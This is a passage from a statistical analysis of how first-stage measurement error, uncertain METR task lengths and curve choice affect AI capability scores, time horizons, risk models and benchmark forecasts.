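A shared error cancels when we compare two systems. Suppose the posterior variance of 0.5 consists of 0.4 from an error common to all systems and 0.1 from each system's own error. First-stage error then contributes a variance of $2 \times 16 \times 0.1 = 3.2$ to the predicted difference between two systems' losses. If the systems' errors were independent, it would contribute $2 \times 16 \times 0.5 = 16$.

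When one system is compared with a fixed limit, none of the first-stage error cancels, so it contributes $16 \times 0.5 = 8$ whether or not other systems share it. Averaging the predicted loss of 20 systems reduces this contribution only to about 6.5 when the error is shared, compared with 0.4 if the errors were independent.

An argument that a new system is no more dangerous than one already in use may still hold despite a benchmark flaw that would invalidate an argument that the new system stays below an absolute limit. But the flaw must affect both systems equally, which it doesn't if the new system has a skill that the test misses and the old system lacks.

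An error shared by two systems also cancels less completely when the risk model is curved. Suppose two systems have estimated log-odds of harm of −4 and −3, or risks of 1.8% and 4.7%. If the test underestimated both log-odds by 1, the true risks are 4.7% and 11.9%. The ranking is unchanged, but the gap grows from 2.9 to 7.2 percentage points. Luijken and colleagues found the same pattern when they shifted every new measurement by a constant. The average predicted risk became wrong, but the model's ability to rank patients barely changed.

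Shared errors also limit how much first-stage error the residual variance can capture. An error common to all the old systems moves the fitted line up or down without adding scatter around it. This does no harm while new systems take the same test, because the error in the line cancels the error in the score. The errors no longer cancel when evaluators switch to another test with its own shared error.

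Suppose the errors in different systems' posterior means have a correlation of 0.3. Of the 8 units of first-stage variance, 5.6 appear as scatter and 2.4 shift the regression line, so the regression estimates a variance of 7.6 instead of 10. For a system that takes a new test, the prediction error includes both the old shared error and a new one, so its variance is $7.6 + 2.4 + 2.4 = 12.4$, and the 95% interval covers about 88% of outcomes. In simulations with a correlation of that size, Larin and Kowal found under-coverage in many methods that had done well with independent errors.

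### The size of the slope

First-stage error affects the prediction only through the slope. If capability has no effect on the loss, errors in measuring capability don't affect the prediction. The table holds the residual variance at 2 and the posterior variance at 0.5. It covers the case where the analyst fitted the line to true capabilities, so the residual variance includes no first-stage error.

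| Slope | Variance from first-stage error | Total variance | Coverage of the plug-in 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 83% |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 62% |
| 15 | 112.5 | 114.5 | 20% |

The size of the understatement depends on the ratio of the second column to the residual variance of 2. When the ratio is 0.25, the interval loses 3 percentage points of coverage, which most people would ignore. When it is 1, the interval misses more than three times as often as it should.

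Even a ratio of a quarter can matter when the safety limit is far from the prediction, for the reason given in the previous section. With a slope of 1 and a limit four plug-in standard deviations above the prediction, the plug-in chance of exceeding the limit is 3 in 100,000, while the correct chance is 17 in 100,000.

Larin and Kowal's study of air pollution is a real example of a small slope. They related modelled pollution to death rates in 452 counties in the southern United States. The plug-in estimate of pollution's effect was nearly identical to the one from their own method, which accounts for first-stage error, although their simulations had led them to expect a bigger difference. They suggest that the real effect was too small for the error to matter. When they replaced it with larger artificial effects, the two methods gave different results.

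If the slope is zero, the test result has no bearing on the harm, so the developer can't use it to argue that the system is safe. On a logistic curve, the slope is also close to zero for any system that is very unlikely to cause harm, but much of the average risk can come from the steeper part of the curve, as in the earlier log-odds example.

### Evidence from accounting and causal inference

Accounting researchers often use generated regressors, such as an estimate of a company's risk of being sued. In *Standard Error Biases When Using Generated Regressors in Accounting Research*, Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2023) show that under general conditions the second-stage coefficients remain consistent, meaning they approach the true values as the data grow. But the standard errors can be too small, and this bias increases as the generated regressor becomes less precise. Chen et al. recommend bootstrapping,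 which repeats the analysis on resampled data.

In a typical accounting study, the coefficients are consistent because one first-step regression produces the values for every company, and its errors shrink as the sample grows. An AI system's score, however, has its own error from its own run of 40 puzzles, and testing more systems doesn't reduce that error. Attenuation, which can halve a slope, would therefore persist in an AI risk model however many systems were in the data.

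A mistake in the first-step regression affects every company's value at once, so it doesn't show up fully as scatter in the second step. The usual formula therefore misses it and gives standard errors that are too small. The same reasoning applies to shared errors in AI tests.

In theory, the understatement can be negligible when the second stage fits a flexible curve instead of a line. *Nonparametric regression with nonparametrically generated covariates* (2012) shows that such a second stage averages over neighbouring cases, so many of the first-stage errors cancel and only a smoothed version of the error affects the fitted curve. In one of the paper's applications, the variance of the fitted curve in very large samples is the same as if the true inputs were known.

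That kind of result is of limited help with AI systems, because there may be only a few dozen to fit. It also applies only to the fitted curve. Predicting the loss from a new system also requires an estimate of that system's capability, and the error in that single estimate doesn't average out.

The best evidence that first-stage error can be small comes from *Instrumental and Proximal Causal Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Zhang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026), which estimates causal effects when something unobserved influences both the cause and the outcome. For example, airline ticket prices and demand both rise in holiday seasons. An "instrument", such as a change in the airline's costs, can isolate the effect of price because it affects demand only by changing the price. The first stage models how the instrument changes the price. The second stage estimates how price affects demand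 using a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves.

They measured the first stage's contribution to the uncertainty by refitting that stage many times on resampled data and recording how much the final curve changed. The second stage's variance was often 10 to 1,000 times larger than the first's. They left first-stage uncertainty out of their main method partly for this reason and partly because including it would have meant giving up an exact formula for the variance.

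Their own coverage figures make that choice look less safe. Nine simulated settings started with coverage below 95%. Including the first-stage variance raised coverage by 3 to 10 percentage points in four of them and by less than one point in the other five, though they report a gain of 3 to 10% where coverage had been below 95%. The largest gain was from 84% to 94%, and coverage in the ticket example rose from 86% to 92%. Apart from the ticket example, which had no strength rating, the larger gains all came with instruments of medium or low strength, which give the first stage less information.

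If the errors were normal and the ratio of first-stage to second-stage variance were the same everywhere, including a first-stage variance one-tenth the size of the second would raise coverage from 84% to only about 86%. To reach 94%, the first-stage variance would have to be about 80% as large as the second. So the first stage was probably far from negligible at the points where the intervals were failing, whatever the typical ratio was. An analyst who wants to leave it out should check the ratio for the particular systems whose predictions matter, because the average over easy cases can be small even when the ratio for those systems is large.

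## How do uncertain task lengths affect AI time horizons?

A capability score can itself come from a two-stage pipeline. METR, a research non-profit, measures an AI system's capability by its time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the system will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. METR first estimates the length of each task, then uses those estimates to fit a curve for each AI system, so errors in the lengths carry over into the horizon.

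A two-hour horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, not how long a system works on its own. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From task lengths to a horizon

METR's test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

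Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It has three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which means averaging their logarithms and converting back. If there are no usable times, a researcher or outside expert estimates the length.
2. Each AI system attempts each task several times, typically eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
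3. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success, $p$, to the task length, $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}.$$

The fit chooses $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each system. When $t = h$, the probability is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate $q$ is

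$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)^{1/\beta},$$

which for 80% gives $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. The two are so far apart because the curve is shallow, with $\beta$ about 0.6.

METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family of one, rather than 16 times.

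The confidence intervals come from a three-level bootstrap. A program randomly draws task families, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. These intervals are wide. In January 2026, METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, by Thomas Kwa, reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

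### Lengths that nobody timed

These calculations all treat $t$ as a known number. The bootstrap may use a task twice or leave it out, but it never changes the task's recorded length.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates rather than measured times. In the original suite, researchers had estimated 21 of the 169 lengths, or 12%. The share is much higher among long tasks. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, says that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have measured lengths.

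Long tasks matter most for measuring a strong system's time horizon. Version 1.1 of METR's suite raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which made the intervals for recent systems considerably narrower (METR, 2026). The extra tasks make the results depend less on which tasks happen to be in the suite. But if most of the new lengths are estimates, the narrower intervals overstate how well METR knows the upper end of the scale.

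In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), Barry measured the noise in task lengths. For the timed attempts, he assumed that each person's time is the true length multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm is normally distributed. He estimated the typical size of this factor from tasks with several successful attempts. About 80% of single attempts take between a third of and 3 times the true length. For the estimated lengths, he used tasks that were estimated first and later completed by people. About 80% of the estimates are between a quarter of and 4 times the true length.

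The standard deviation of the natural logarithm of length is 0.78 for one attempt and 1.05 for one estimate. Averaging four attempts halves the standard deviation, so that 80% of recorded lengths are within a factor of about 1.65.

The standard deviation of 1.05 for estimates may be too low, because it comes from tasks that somebody finished. Estimates for tasks that nobody finished, which include many of the longest, could easily be less accurate. Barry also recalls hearing that, for some tasks, only 60% of estimates were within a factor of 3, whereas a standard deviation of 1.05 implies about 70%.

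The shape of the noise is also uncertain. Barry found that the logarithms of the human times fit a normal distribution reasonably well. Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate who reanalysed METR's individual attempts, found much heavier tails, with occasional times far from the others for the same task.

Some errors affect many tasks in the same direction, so averaging doesn't reduce them. METR measures task lengths using only successful attempts, and people could give up on tasks that were going badly. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, most attempts also effectively stopped at eight hours. If a typical professional needs ten hours for a task, its recorded length would then come from the few who were unusually fast. Kwa acknowledges that counting an unsuccessful attempt as evidence of a longer task would increase the lengths.

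Other errors make the task lengths too long. METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says its lengths probably overstate the time an expert needs, because the people METR hires lack the background that someone doing the job would have. On a handful of real issues in METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If every length is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the fitted curves are otherwise unchanged. An error that affects only the long tasks is more harmful because it changes the shape of the curve.

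### Why independent errors still bias the horizon

Suppose a system has a true 50% horizon of 16 hours and completes 75% of 4-hour tasks and 25% of 64-hour tasks. Suppose also that the recorded length is right for half of all tasks, four times too long for a quarter, and four times too short for a quarter.

If the suite contained equal numbers of tasks at every length, half of the tasks recorded as 16 hours would really take 16 hours, a quarter would take 4 hours, and a quarter would take 64 hours. The easier and harder tasks would cancel out, so the system would complete 50% of them and the 50% horizon would still be right.

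But METR's suite has no 64-hour tasks. Without them, two-thirds of the tasks recorded as 16 hours really take 16 hours, and one-third take 4. The system completes 58% of these tasks, so the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond 16 hours and the reported horizon is too long. More generally, as Barry explains, the most extreme values in noisy data are probably exaggerated. The problem mostly doesn't affect weaker systems, because the suite has plenty of tasks both longer and shorter than their horizons.

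The 80% horizon is biased even in the middle of the suite. For the same system, it is a little under 3 hours. Among tasks recorded at that length, the system completes 92% of those that really take a quarter of the recorded time and 57% of those that really take four times as long. The easy tasks raise the success rate at most 12 points above 80%, while the hard ones lower it by 23. The average is 77%, so the fitted curve reaches 80% only at a shorter length. The same averaging effect lowers a predicted probability on the upper half of any logistic curve.

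Both effects make the fitted curve too shallow, like the attenuated slope in the loss example. Barry showed how sensitive the horizon is to this by replacing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this change can only improve performance, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The real data include a few failures on easy tasks, which make the fitted curve shallower. A task that takes hours but is recorded as taking ten minutes produces the same kind of failure.

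The bootstrap doesn't correct this. Independent errors in the lengths add scatter to the results, and resampling the tasks captures some of that scatter, which widens the interval. But every resample draws from the same mislabelled tasks, so the interval is centred on a biased value. Resampling also can't detect a shared error, such as a tendency to overestimate long tasks, because that error adds no scatter.

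### Correcting the bias with SIMEX

Barry couldn't remove the noise from the recorded lengths, but he could add more and see what happened. SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", uses the effect of added noise to estimate what the result would be with none. His version works as follows:

1. Set the existing noise level. For a task with $n$ successful human attempts, Barry gave the logarithm of the length an error variance of $0.78^2/n$. For an estimated length, he used $1.05^2$. He assumed no error for the suite's very short tasks, which METR staff had timed in a different way and which hardly affect the results.
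2. Add noise. Choose a multiple $k$, and multiply each length by a random factor whose logarithm has $k$ times the variance from step 1. At $k = 1$, the lengths contain twice the original noise variance. Barry made 200 noisier datasets for each value of $k$.
3. Refit the success curve to every dataset and record the horizon.
4. Fit a trend to the horizons. With $H_0$ for the original horizon and $H_k$ for the horizon with added noise, Barry used $H_k / H_0 = e^{ck}$ and estimated $c$.
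5. Extend the trend back to $k = -1$, where the noise variance would be zero. The corrected horizon is $H_0\,e^{-c}$.

For Claude Opus 4.6 and the standard logistic curve, the 50% horizon falls by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies a $c$ of about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance would *lengthen* the horizon to nearly 19 hours on average. The 80% horizon rises by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The corrected curve is steeper, with a $\beta$ of almost 0.8 instead of 0.6.

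The answer depends on the assumed shape of the trend, because no data exist for negative $k$. In the earlier loss example, test error reduced a true slope of 4 to a fitted slope of 2. Adding noise with one and two times the original variance would reduce it further, to 1.33 and 1. The exact formula, $4/(2+k)$, gives the true slope of 4 at $k = -1$, but an exponential trend like Barry's, fitted to the same three slopes, gives only about 2.9. The error may not be in the same direction for time horizons, but a trend that fits the noisier data fairly well can still leave much of the bias uncorrected.

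Barry also applied SIMEX with other success curves. One has a "reliability ceiling": it multiplies every predicted probability by 0.995, so even trivial tasks have some risk of failure. Another uses the same slope for all AI systems. The Weibull curve treats failure at a task like death in a survival study, and LOESS fits straight lines to neighbouring tasks instead of assuming one overall shape.

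| Success curve | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | +9% |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 1 h 25 min | +11% |
| Logistic with one slope for all systems | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | −6% |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | +9% |
| LOESS | No result | – | 1 h 23 min | +23% |

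LOESS has no 50% result because some of the noisier fits never fell to 50%. The curve with a common slope changes least, probably because noise in the long tasks can't flatten a single system's curve. The common-slope curve also had a low uncorrected 50% horizon, at about 8 hours 20 minutes.

The correction narrows the range of 50% horizons across the four curves from about 8.4–12 hours to 6.8–7.9 hours. This suggests that the curves disagreed partly because they differed in their sensitivity to noise. But all four corrections assume the same noise in the same task lengths, so their agreement is weak evidence that 7 or 8 hours is right.

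The choice of tasks matters about as much. Without the publicly available tasks, the standard curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 an uncorrected horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes, and SIMEX reduces it to 5 hours 20 minutes.

### A simpler check, and other systems

Barry also capped the recorded task lengths at eight hours, because he had good reason to think that several tasks take at least that long. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10 to 15%. The 80% horizons and the horizons of older systems changed less.

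The eight-hour cap doesn't correct overestimates below it, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours. Some systems still had horizons above eight hours with the cap in place, and Barry takes this as a sign that gross overestimates of the longest tasks don't explain the results. That inference is reasonable but limited, because any horizon above the cap comes from extending the curve beyond all the data.

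For systems older than Claude Opus 4.5, SIMEX made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon. All systems share the same recorded task lengths, but the errors in those lengths don't cancel when we compare a strong new system with a weaker old one. They inflate the new system's horizon and leave the old one's almost unchanged, so the new system's lead looks larger than it is.

Kwa and colleagues had already tried adding random noise to the task lengths, and Kwa reports that it had minimal impact on the trend in horizons over time. This is compatible with Barry's result because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. An error of 36% in the latest horizon can therefore matter a great deal for that system but have very little effect on a trend over several years.

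### How far to trust the corrected figures

Barry warns readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. When he added as much noise to the task lengths as he thinks they already contain, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon rose by 0 to 150% across the middle 95% of the simulated datasets. If the existing noise had inflated the horizon by 150%, undoing it would mean dividing by 2.5, a reduction of 60%. Overall, he thinks the 50% horizons of the strongest systems should be reduced by roughly 30%, but he can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. That would put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from 12 hours down to less than 5. For 80% horizons, he suggests an increase of perhaps 20%, but can't rule out anything from 0 to 50%.

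He considers neither SIMEX nor the cap conclusive, and he thinks task selection adds more uncertainty than noise in task lengths. The published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction, already account for task selection, and most of his alternative horizons fall inside them.

SIMEX mainly corrects bias. It lowers the estimate from 12 hours to 7.6 but doesn't provide an interval around the new value. The range from 0 to 60% is a rough judgment about the size of the correction and leaves out the uncertainty from task selection. An analyst who reports 7 hours 38 minutes as the capability level is still plugging in a single value without its uncertainty.

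The analyst could get an interval by repeating the whole SIMEX procedure on every bootstrap resample, ideally with a different plausible noise level each time. With 200 noisier datasets per noise multiple and 10,000 resamples, that takes two million curve fits for each multiple and each AI system. Barry computed only point estimates because even those took a lot of computation.

In the earlier examples, ignoring first-stage error usually made a system look safer than the evidence justified. Here, ignoring it makes the strongest systems look more capable at the 50% level. Correcting for the error would therefore help a developer making an inability argument if the limit were a 50% horizon of, say, ten hours, but would count slightly against the developer if the limit were an 80% horizon.

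### Models that treat task lengths as unknown

In March 2026, Barry planned to continue with simulations and with Bayesian models that account for the noise directly. Such models treat each task's true length as unknown and use the human times or the researcher's estimate as evidence about it. METR does not appear to have published one by October 2026. In September, its results page still described the original procedure. The page also had a notice, added in May along with Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

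Before he wrote the SIMEX analysis, Barry built a Bayesian version of the time-horizon model, which he described in the comments on *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. That post is an independent Bayesian reanalysis by Jonas Moss that treats human times as known, which Moss says makes its intervals too narrow. Barry's model handles timed and estimated tasks separately. For recent systems, its 80% horizons were about twice METR's, a difference in the direction SIMEX predicts. Its 50% horizons were also often somewhat higher than METR's, which SIMEX does not predict. Barry attributes some of the increase to the way his model selects data, and the results used the older, smaller suite, so they don't refute the SIMEX correction, but they are a reason to doubt its size.

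Korenblit added unknown task lengths to Moss's model. He reports that increasing the assumed noise in the estimated lengths from a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.25 changed little. He posted this preliminary work as a comment and published the code, so anyone can check it.

In an October 2026 analysis, Nguyen and Fithian model each task as having its own unknown difficulty for AI systems, which varies around a smooth function of the time humans take. They find that this function is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, an error in a task's length hardly changes its predicted difficulty, but a small change in a system's success rate changes its horizon a lot. For some systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, their estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

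Their model still takes the recorded human times as given, so its spread of difficulty around the curve combines real differences between tasks of the same length with errors in the recorded lengths. In the discussion of Moss's analysis, Kwa argues that a horizon should include the differences in difficulty but not the measurement error, because it is meant to describe a random task of a given true length. To separate the two, METR would need several people to complete the same task, but for most of its longest tasks it has no time from a successful human attempt.

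## How reliable are forecasts built on estimated capability scores?

Safety planning also needs forecasts about AI systems that don't exist yet. Forecasters usually fit a curve to the capability scores of past systems and extend it into the future. The scores are estimates from one model, but they become the data for a second model, the curve. The forecast also depends on which curve the forecaster chose.

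### From release date to benchmark score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted how well the best AI agents would do on three benchmarks. An agent here is a language model with software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands and edit files. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Cybench is the set of hacking puzzles that the cyber risk models use. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, where a score of 1 matches human experts.

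Their forecasts use an Elo rating, an estimate of how often people prefer a model's answers, as an intermediate step. The website Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons.

The first step fits a straight line to the frontier models, meaning the best ones at each date:

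$$z_i = c\,x_i + d,$$

where $x_i$ is the release date and $z_i$ the rating. The second step fits a sigmoid, $\sigma$ (the logistic curve again), that turns a rating into a benchmark score $y_j$:

$$y_j = \sigma(e\,z_j + f).$$

This second fit uses all the models with scores, on the assumption that a given rating corresponds to the same score for frontier models as for other models.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $y = \sigma(ec\,x + ed + f)$, which is a sigmoid in release date, the same shape as a forecast made directly from the date. Going through Elo can still help because the second step uses data from many models that were never at the frontier. Some errors in the ratings also cancel out. If every rating were 50 points too high, $d$ would rise, $f$ would fall, and the forecast would stay the same.

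Random errors in individual ratings don't cancel out, because noise in the input flattens the second curve, which predicts skill at fixing software from ratings. The forecast therefore underestimates the rate of progress. This effect is probably small, because popular models collect many votes. A bigger worry is that developers can tune a model to please voters without making it better at fixing software, in which case ratings would rise faster than skill.

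### The backtest

Before making their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. They sorted the models by date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for frontier models, where 0.1 means a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

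| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through a principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The principal component is a weighted combination of a model's scores on several benchmarks that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It did best, but the real forecasts used Elo because almost every frontier model had an Elo rating, while many lacked some of the benchmark scores.

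An intermediate score doesn't always improve a forecast. Forecasts from training compute were much worse when made through Elo than when made directly, so a poor first stage can lose more accuracy than the second stage gains.

They also tested the second step by itself, using each model's actual rating, and got an error of 0.080. The error for the whole route was 0.095, so predicting the rating probably contributes a little under a third of the squared error, since $(0.095^2 - 0.080^2)/0.095^2 \approx 0.29$. This estimate is rough because the 0.080 covers all models and the 0.095 covers only frontier models. There were few frontier models, and some test windows were only two months long, so even the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

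### What the bootstrap probably includes

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, assuming that developers use the best public scaffolds. They expected these agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. With their own simple scaffold, they forecast 54% for January 2026 and 90% only in January 2028. The scaffold greatly affects a model's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

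They computed the interval from 10,000 bootstrap samples but don't say what they resampled. They do mention that the median date across the samples need not equal the forecast from all the data points, which suggests that each sample leaves out some models. If so, each sample gives a new pair of fitted curves and a new date for reaching a score of $q$:

$$x_q = \frac{\log\frac{q}{1-q} - f - e\,d}{e\,c}.$$

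The spread of these dates reflects uncertainty about $c$, $d$, $e$ and $f$. It probably leaves out the scatter of individual models around the curves, since the paper doesn't mention adding it. If so, the interval describes when the fitted curve reaches 90%, rather than when an actual agent does.

The formula also explains why the interval extends 5 months before the central date but 18 months after it, since the date comes from dividing by a slope. If an agent needs two more years at the estimated rate, a rate one-third higher shortens that time by six months, but a rate one-third lower adds a year. Pimpale and colleagues found this longer tail towards late dates on all three benchmarks. It would appear even if fast and slow progress were equally likely.

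### How the forecasts turned out

*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions of 421 people surveyed about a year earlier.

| Benchmark | Forecast by Pimpale and colleagues for January 2026 | Median survey forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
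| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The first two forecasts missed by 6 and 16 percentage points, a root-mean-square error of 12 points, which is somewhat worse than the 9.5 points in the backtest. The RE-Bench comparison is less fair because the forecast of 0.73 assumed little work on scaffolds and the result of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems.

The forecast error on Cybench matters most for predicting harm, because a cyber risk model for 2026 that used this forecast would have started from a score 16 points too low.

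Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that published a summary of the work, adds that some of the authors already thought their estimates too conservative. Spending extra computing time on reasoning before answering was just starting to improve scores, but nearly all their data came from older models that don't do this, so resampling those models could not have revealed the improvement.

The best agents seem to have reached 90% on SWE-bench Verified close to the forecast date. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, up from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified the Mythos scores. RE-Bench scores passed 1 by the end of 2025, a year ahead of the central forecast of December 2026. The forecast's interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so the result was likely to fall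 inside it.

The SWE-bench scores also give some idea of the scatter that the bootstrap probably omits. The forecast rises from 87% in January to 90% in March, or by about 0.15 a month in log-odds. At the end of 2025, the actual score was about 0.46 log-odds below the forecast curve, so agents were roughly three months behind the forecast. By April 2026 the score was about 0.4 above the curve, or roughly three months ahead.

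Suppose this scatter is typically three months. If we treat each side of the interval as half of a normal distribution, adding the scatter moves the early end from October 2025 to about August 2025. The late end moves by only about a month, because it was already much further from the central estimate. Leaving out the scatter therefore matters most for early arrival, which is what someone preparing safeguards needs to know about.

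### A score that changed its meaning

An accurate forecast of a benchmark score can still be wrong about the capability. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen some of the problems or solutions in training. OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions.

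Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed only about 6% of the problems and must have passed the tests on well over half of the flawed problems that OpenAI identified. It may have guessed what the tests required or seen the solutions. We can't tell from the score how much of the increase from 80.8% came from better programming.

The flaws also affect the shape of the second curve. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that scores on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench can rise to 100%. For RE-Bench they set a ceiling of 1.67, the average of the benchmark creators' estimates of the best achievable performance on each problem. The maximum scores listed in the forecasting survey, however, average 1.82. The choice of ceiling makes a large difference near the top of the scale. A score of 93.9% corresponds to log-odds of 2.7 if the ceiling is 100% and 4.4 if it is 95%.

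Estimates of the error rate in SWE-bench Verified also differ. Epoch AI put it at 5 to 10% and noted that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems in its own runs. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page.

A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, an online discussion of the release, converted SWE-bench scores into time horizons. A score increase from 80.8% to 93.9% raised the imputed 50% horizon from 6 hours to 34. The commenter had never published the method because, without a known ceiling, the derived horizons "could really be anything".

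### A trend through time horizons

The other common forecast extends METR's time horizons. In METR's version, the first stage estimates a horizon $h_i$ for each AI system from its results on timed tasks, and the second fits a line to the logarithms:

$$\log_2 h_i = \alpha + \frac{x_i}{D} + u_i,$$

where $x_i$ is again the release date, $D$ is the doubling time and $u_i$ is scatter.

Here the estimated horizons are the outcome of the second model instead of its input, so independent errors in them add scatter without flattening the trend line. Errors that grow over time do change its slope, and noise in the task lengths produces such errors because it inflates only the strongest systems' horizons. Barry's 36% downward correction for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 0.64 doublings, or just under three months of progress at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

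That doubling time comes from Jonas Moss's reanalysis, which replaces the two stages with one joint model. The model belongs to item response theory, which educational researchers developed for exams. The probability that system $i$ completes task $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the system's ability, $b_j$ the task's difficulty, and $a_j$ how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the human time, plus a random amount for each task. Ability follows a curve over release dates, plus a random amount for each system.

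The model estimates everything in one fit, so uncertainty about each system's ability carries over into the trend. The random term for each system also allows for scatter around the curve. Under exponential growth, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 3.7 to 5.1 months. However, a joint model carries forward only the uncertainty it includes. Moss warns that this one treats the recorded human times as exact, which makes all the intervals too narrow and "could be a big deal".

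Moss fitted four curves for ability over time: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic, which means accelerating growth; a power law, which allows either faster or slower growth than exponential; and an S-curve that levels off. All four fit about equally well. Their Brier scores, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the actual result, were nearly identical at 0.067. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon were very different:

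| Curve | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

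The dates are means, with 95% intervals in brackets. Moss takes the 125-year threshold for an automated programmer from the forecasting group AI Futures.

Kwa replied that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data and again found little difference in fit, but none of them fit the 2024 change of pace well. Growth was much slower before that change, so the forecast also depends on the starting date. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months over six years. A hundredfold increase in the horizon would take 46 months at that rate but only 29 at Moss's.

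### Typical tasks and random tasks

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. The claim depends on what "80% success" means. A system's *typical* 80% horizon is the task length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. Its *random-task* 80% horizon, which Moss calls marginal, is the task length at which it completes 80% of randomly picked tasks of that length.

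At a 50% success rate, the typical and random-task horizons are equal. At 80%, the random-task horizon is shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate by more than unusually easy ones can raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's model gives a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a random-task horizon of 0.8 minutes. METR's figure was about 15 minutes.

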